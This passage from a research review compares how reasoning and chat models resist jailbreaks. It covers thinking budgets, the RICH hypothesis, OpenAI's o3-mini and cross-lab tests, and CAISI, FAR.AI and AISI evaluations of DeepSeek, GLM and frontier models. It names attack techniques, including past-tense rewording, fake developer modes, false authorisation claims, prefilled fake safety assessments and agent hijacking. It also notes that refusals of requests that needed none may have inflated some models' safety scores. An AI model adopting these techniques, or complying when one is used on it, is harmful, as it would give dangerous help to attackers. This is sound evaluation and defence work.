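| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash (ByteDance, closed) | 4.1% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

For the two closed models, Yang reused attacks that had succeeded on the open ones. Three other kinds of attack mostly gave the same result. An attack that puts an example of compliance in the prompt succeeded on 75.6% of AdvBench requests to Qwen3 1.7B with thinking off and 55.2% with it on.

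Yang's larger claims are less well supported. Yang also reports a big effect for DeepSeek, but compares separate models, such as a distilled Llama with Meta's chat version, so differences in training could explain it. The Qwen3 results for the AutoDAN attack are almost identical on AdvBench and HarmBench, which is implausible for two different sets of requests and may be a copying error. The grading also probably favoured the mode without thinking. Yang's instructions to the graders include a sample response with its chain of thought, which suggests that harmful text in the reasoning counted against the model.

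Grading cannot explain a similar result from Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested models on WildJailbreak with normal thinking, with no thinking, and with the chain of thought replaced by a summary that GPT-4o had written. Their refusal rates for normal thinking match the share of safe final answers in their own breakdown, so the chain of thought did not affect these scores. The last two columns give scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

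| Model | Refusals, normal | Refusals, summary | Refusals, no thinking | MMLU-Pro, normal | MMLU-Pro, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 10.7% | 11.6% | 59.7% | 72.9 | 48.2 |
| R1 distilled, 70B | 28.3% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 71.6 | 41.2 |
| s1.1-32B | 4.9% | 4.7% | 11.2% | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 12.5% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 39.0 | 16.0 |

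OpenThinker is a pair of Qwen chat models fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. Every model refused more jailbreaks when it answered without thinking, though only QwQ and the distilled 70B model improved dramatically. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern earlier in R1's distilled models. Without thinking, most of the models also lost a good deal of their general ability, and Zhao and colleagues did not report how they treated harmless requests.

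The length of the reasoning made little difference. A summary of the reasoning led to about as many refusals as the full version, so the harm seems to come from what the model concludes while thinking.

Yang tried to change those conclusions by starting the chain of thought with a sentence that committed the model to checking whether the request was safe and refusing if it was not. With thinking on, this cut GCG's success rate against Qwen3 8B from 26.0% to 0.6% on HarmBench and from 9.2% to zero on AdvBench. Yang did not report how the models then treated harmless requests.

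A later study, *RAPO* (2026), found that safety reasoning made up a significantly larger share of the chain of thought when a model refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, but it would explain why a bigger thinking budget can fail to help, since a complicated jailbreak gives the model more to think about besides safety.

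Yang, and Zhao and colleagues, both point out that harmful or worse responses tended to follow longer chains of thought. This is weak evidence that long thinking causes harm, because a model that decides to comply has to plan an answer and so may think longer than one that refuses. OpenAI's results show that the pattern can mislead. Within a compute level, attacks succeeded more often when the model thought for unusually long, but raising the level made attacks less successful.

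### Does extra thinking help only robust models?

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, tried to explain why thinking helps in some cases and not others. Under their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), extra computation protects a model more when its training data resembles the components of the attacked input. A model trained on nothing like the attack misreads the input, and further reasoning only builds on the mistake.

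The main experiment compared InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open reasoning model that accepts images, with a version whose image-processing component had been retrained to be less affected by small malicious changes to an image. Both versions classified 200 altered photographs from the Attack-Bard set, with thinking budgets of up to thousands of tokens. Thinking longer made the retrained version significantly more accurate but helped the original little. For a picture of a weevil, the retrained version's reasoning mentioned the insect's long snout 28 times. The original's reasoning concluded that there was no snout, and it gave the wrong answer.

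Thinking longer had helped only a little against the same photographs in OpenAI's study. According to McDonald and colleagues, a version of o1 that could process images was still fooled by 39% of them at the highest compute level, down from 46%.

McDonald and colleagues also compared three related chat models that had been trained lightly, moderately and heavily to resist image attacks. Asking the models to reason before classifying a photograph raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% in the least robust model, from 56.0% to 65.5% in the middle one and from 62.0% to 73.0% in the most robust. They counted only the last two gains as statistically significant, but their threshold was strict, and the first gain is not much smaller than the second.

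A clearer difference appeared when the researchers repeated a safety instruction in the prompt up to five times, as a crude way to add computation. At the larger of two attack strengths, the number of steps an attack needed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the least robust model and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust.

More robust models did not always gain more from thinking longer, however. Some retrained versions of InternVL started with higher accuracy on attacked images but improved less. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible gain.

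### Would this explain o1 and R1?

RICH suggests that the difference between the two models comes from their training. OpenAI trained o1 on examples of applying its safety rules, so a disguised request would look more familiar to o1, and extra thinking would help it recognise which rule applied. R1 had seen fewer such examples, so extra thinking would help it less.

There is little evidence for that account, because McDonald and colleagues tested only attacks on images. The account also assumes that longer thinking does not help R1, which none of these experiments measured. Zhao and colleagues tested the full R1 with normal thinking but left it out of the comparison in which they removed thinking. Asking R1 to think for longer would not be enough to test this, since *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 could not control the length of its reasoning. A tester would have to force longer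 thinking, as Wu and colleagues did with the distilled models.

Two results from smaller models fit RICH poorly. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including two that had been through STAR-1's safety training and should gain more from longer thinking if RICH is right. Longer thinking made little difference to how any of the 12 handled harmful requests, although plain requests may be too easy to reveal a difference. In Yang's tests, Qwen3 8B was already robust to GCG attacks on AdvBench with thinking off, resisting nearly all of them, yet turning thinking on did not help.

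Zaremba and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in their discussion of limits. They write that a model can respond safely under attack only if it can tell instructions from other text, a safety specification exists, and the model has learned that specification and can apply it to unfamiliar cases. Extra thinking helps only with applying the specification. If DeepSeek never taught R1 one, R1 may have learned too little about the rules for longer thinking to help. Researchers could test this by teaching R1 a safety specification and comparing the effect of longer thinking before and after.

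## Did good scores on old attacks carry over to new ones?

Good scores on old attacks only partly carried over to new ones. When people wrote new attacks, o1 remained harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o, but o3-mini's advantage depended on how OpenAI ran the test. By 2026 the best-protected closed models resisted most publicly known attacks, but expert testers could still find new jailbreaks within hours.

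### Two human tests of o3-mini

Before releasing o3-mini in January 2025, OpenAI had people attack a near-final version of it in two different ways.

The first was a public contest in the Gray Swan Arena, a website where people compete to jailbreak AI models. Starting on 4 January, contestants tried to get illicit advice, political persuasion, and material on extremism, hate crimes and self-harm. An attack succeeded only if OpenAI's moderation software flagged the response and a second classifier also found complete, usable instructions or other harmful content. These are the average success rates per user:

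| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% |
| o1-mini | 3.7% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% |
| o1 | 1.9% |

o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o on StrongREJECT did not carry over to the arena, where only o1 did clearly better. OpenAI did not publish the number of contestants or attempts, so the small differences between the other three models may be due to chance.

All four rates are low, but they are rates per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 4.0% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At o1's rate of 1.9%, the chance would still be 62%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may do better.

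The second test was a blind comparison. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, wrote prompts they expected to draw harmful responses. For each prompt, they saw responses from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini side by side, without the models' names. The models could browse the web and run code. Bioterrorism (14.2%) and hacking (13.8%) were the most common subjects.

The red-teamers then rated the responses for safety, as did other red-teamers and an outside data-labelling company. OpenAI used the ratings to estimate how often each model would beat another:

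| Comparison | Rated by the attacker | Rated by other red-teamers | Rated by the outside company |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 safer than GPT-4o | 71.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini safer than GPT-4o | 73.3% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini safer than o1 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

In this test o3-mini was as safe as o1, and both were much safer than GPT-4o.

### Why the two tests disagree

OpenAI included a conversation in the comparison only if at least one response seemed unsafe. The percentages therefore measure how often each model was safer in those conversations, but not how common such conversations were. Suppose red-teamers have 1,000 conversations and see nothing unsafe in 940 of them. If o1 gives the safer response in 48 of the other 60, it wins 80% of the comparisons, even though both models seemed safe in 94% of all the conversations.

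The arena rates can be converted to the same form by assuming that contestants sent every prompt to both GPT-4o and o1, and that no prompt worked on both. GPT-4o would then have failed 4.0 times for every 1.9 failures by o1, so o1 would have been safer in 4.0 / (4.0 + 1.9), or 68%, of the cases where one of them failed. That is close to the 72% from the attackers' own ratings. The same calculation for o3-mini gives 53%, far below the 73% to 83% in the table.

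OpenAI did not explain the disagreement, but the two tests differed in ways that could explain it. A contestant in the arena could keep adjusting an attack to suit one model, while a red-teamer in the blind test sent the same prompt to all three. The arena's definition of success was also stricter. A vague answer to a harmful request could lose a comparison in the blind test but might not count as a successful attack in the arena. If GPT-4o often gave such answers, it would look worse in the blind test than in the arena.

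Raters may also have favoured refusals. GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the red-teamers' requests, o3-mini 56.0% and o1 63.5%. OpenAI noted that not all of the requests needed a refusal, so some of the reasoning models' advantage may have come from excessive caution.

### OpenAI's tests of August 2025

OpenAI (2025) published its half of the joint exercise with Anthropic on 27 August. It compared four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) with two chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models for the exercise, so the results should reflect the models' own training more closely than most comparisons of closed models do.

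The main jailbreak test, StrongREJECT v2, applied about 20 variations to each of 60 questions. OpenAI scored the models by goodness@0.1, so each score depended on roughly the two most harmful responses to each question. All four reasoning models were generally robust, though each failed on at least a few prompts. The chat models were clearly easier to jailbreak.

After reading many of the responses marked as failures, OpenAI concluded that errors by its autograder explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and the higher-scoring o3 and o4-mini. The autograder recognised blunt refusals but often marked tactful redirections as compliance.

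In one example, a landlord asked how to hide a dislike of certain tenants while staying within anti-discrimination law. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination and passed. Opus 4 described how to screen all applicants by the same lawful criteria, and the autograder counted this as a successful jailbreak. Such grading errors affected every model, the Claude models most, but were too few to explain the chat models' low scores.

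Old role-play attacks, simple translation and very long prompts full of examples had largely stopped working on Claude. In some cases, though, Claude resisted a request in a less common language, such as Guarani, only because it did not understand it, just as GPT-3.5 resisted requests encoded in Base64. This protection may disappear as models improve.

Rewording requests in the past tense was the most effective attack on Claude. It also worked often on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It worked less well on o3, but at least one version succeeded on o4-mini, which explained how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors. Most of o3's failures involved Base64, less common languages or several attacks combined.

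OpenAI also ran its maths-tutor test, where users try to get the answer by ordinary persuasion instead of ciphers or strange formatting. Every model resisted far-fetched stories, such as a claim that the tutor had won an award and could break the rules for a day. Believable stories worked much better. The most effective prompt, which worked on all but one model, calmly presented the user as a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson.

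Claude did better in this test with reasoning disabled. Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin, though some of that gap may come from other differences between the two models. OpenAI's chat models did worse, so the result does not show that reasoning is generally harmful.

The two best models in the tutor test, o3 and Sonnet 4, failed on different prompts. o3 failed more often when the user cited an outside authority or a kind motive, such as helping a blind student. Sonnet 4 resisted those appeals but failed more often when the user claimed that the tutoring rules had changed. A test with more prompts of one kind could therefore reverse their ranking.

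Another OpenAI test showed that the choice of attacks can favour one company's models. Red-teamers had found conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their system instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to the other models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3, which OpenAI said it expected because the attacks had targeted its own models. The attacks in the older benchmarks targeted chat models, so those benchmarks probably favour new reasoning models in the same way.

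Attackers also soon found ways to target the reasoning itself.

### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's models remained easy to jailbreak with known attacks. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published tests of R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open models.

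R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was added, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Eight months after Cisco's test, the update had brought little improvement.

The announcement was partly political, and the US commerce secretary described the study as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". Still, the 94% figure is plausible, since DeepSeek itself had reported 86% for the original R1 without its filter.

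TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports similar results, with compliance rates of 95–100% for DeepSeek's models and 5–12% for the American ones. It also says CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. That cannot be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so their makers' filters may have lowered their compliance rates. It could be true of gpt-oss, and if the 5–12% range includes gpt-oss running without a filter, training alone can make an open model much more resistant than R1 to public jailbreaks.

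CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested in 2026, shows how misleading a score on plain requests can be. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, asked it for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. V4-Pro refused every direct request. FAR.AI then tried three attacks that need little skill:

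| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that simulates a test mode for developers | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim that the user has special authorisation | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| A fake safety assessment placed at the start of the model's response | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

These are averages across all subjects, and no attack fell below 98% in any subject. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API (the interface developers use to access a model), so any filter DeepSeek applied there did not stop the attacks.

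Someone had already posted the attack in the first row on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. It resembles the role-play attacks that had mostly stopped working on Claude by August 2025. DeepSeek had evidently taught V4-Pro to refuse plain requests without making it resist a public jailbreak.

V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, whereas GPT-4o's answers tended to get worse under the attacks that best prevented refusals.

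CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious hacking requests and, for each model, selected the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak often made its responses less detailed.

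However, GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how the request was framed. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, with no openly malicious purpose, and it never refused. Anyone who downloads an open model can also alter its weights to remove its refusals, so they offer limited protection against a determined user.

### The best-defended models in 2026

Most evidence on new attacks against closed models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading systems. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. This measure suits new attacks better than a fixed benchmark because the testers can change their approach for each model.

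AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that every system could still be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies.

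AISI's Davies (2025) reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported that open models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097), and attributed improvements in it to investment in safeguards.

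AISI continued to break the safeguards of new models in 2026. In February it announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its researchers then spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked.

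The next model, GPT-5.6, had the same problem. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. The jailbroken model could still carry out long hacking tasks and appeared to lose none of its skill. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

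FAR.AI reached a more favourable result for the released GPT-5.6 Sol. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July, it broke known jailbreaks into their basic techniques and wrote software to recombine them. It sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defined this as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject:

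| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for hacking alone |

AISI and FAR.AI probably got different results for GPT-5.6 partly because they used different attacks. FAR.AI's software recombined published techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones. Before FAR.AI tested the released model, OpenAI had also blocked the attacks that AISI reported. FAR.AI cautioned that it had not tried every attack, and that for some models a skilled attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as its basic estimate assumed.

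Claude Fable 5 was also jailbroken. Schneier on Security ran the headline *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) a month before the leaderboard appeared. The two reports are compatible because a jailbreak can work on some requests without being universal.

In December 2026, AISI tested how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could hack. It disabled their cyber safeguards for these tests (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the results do not show whether OpenAI's newest models are harder to jailbreak.
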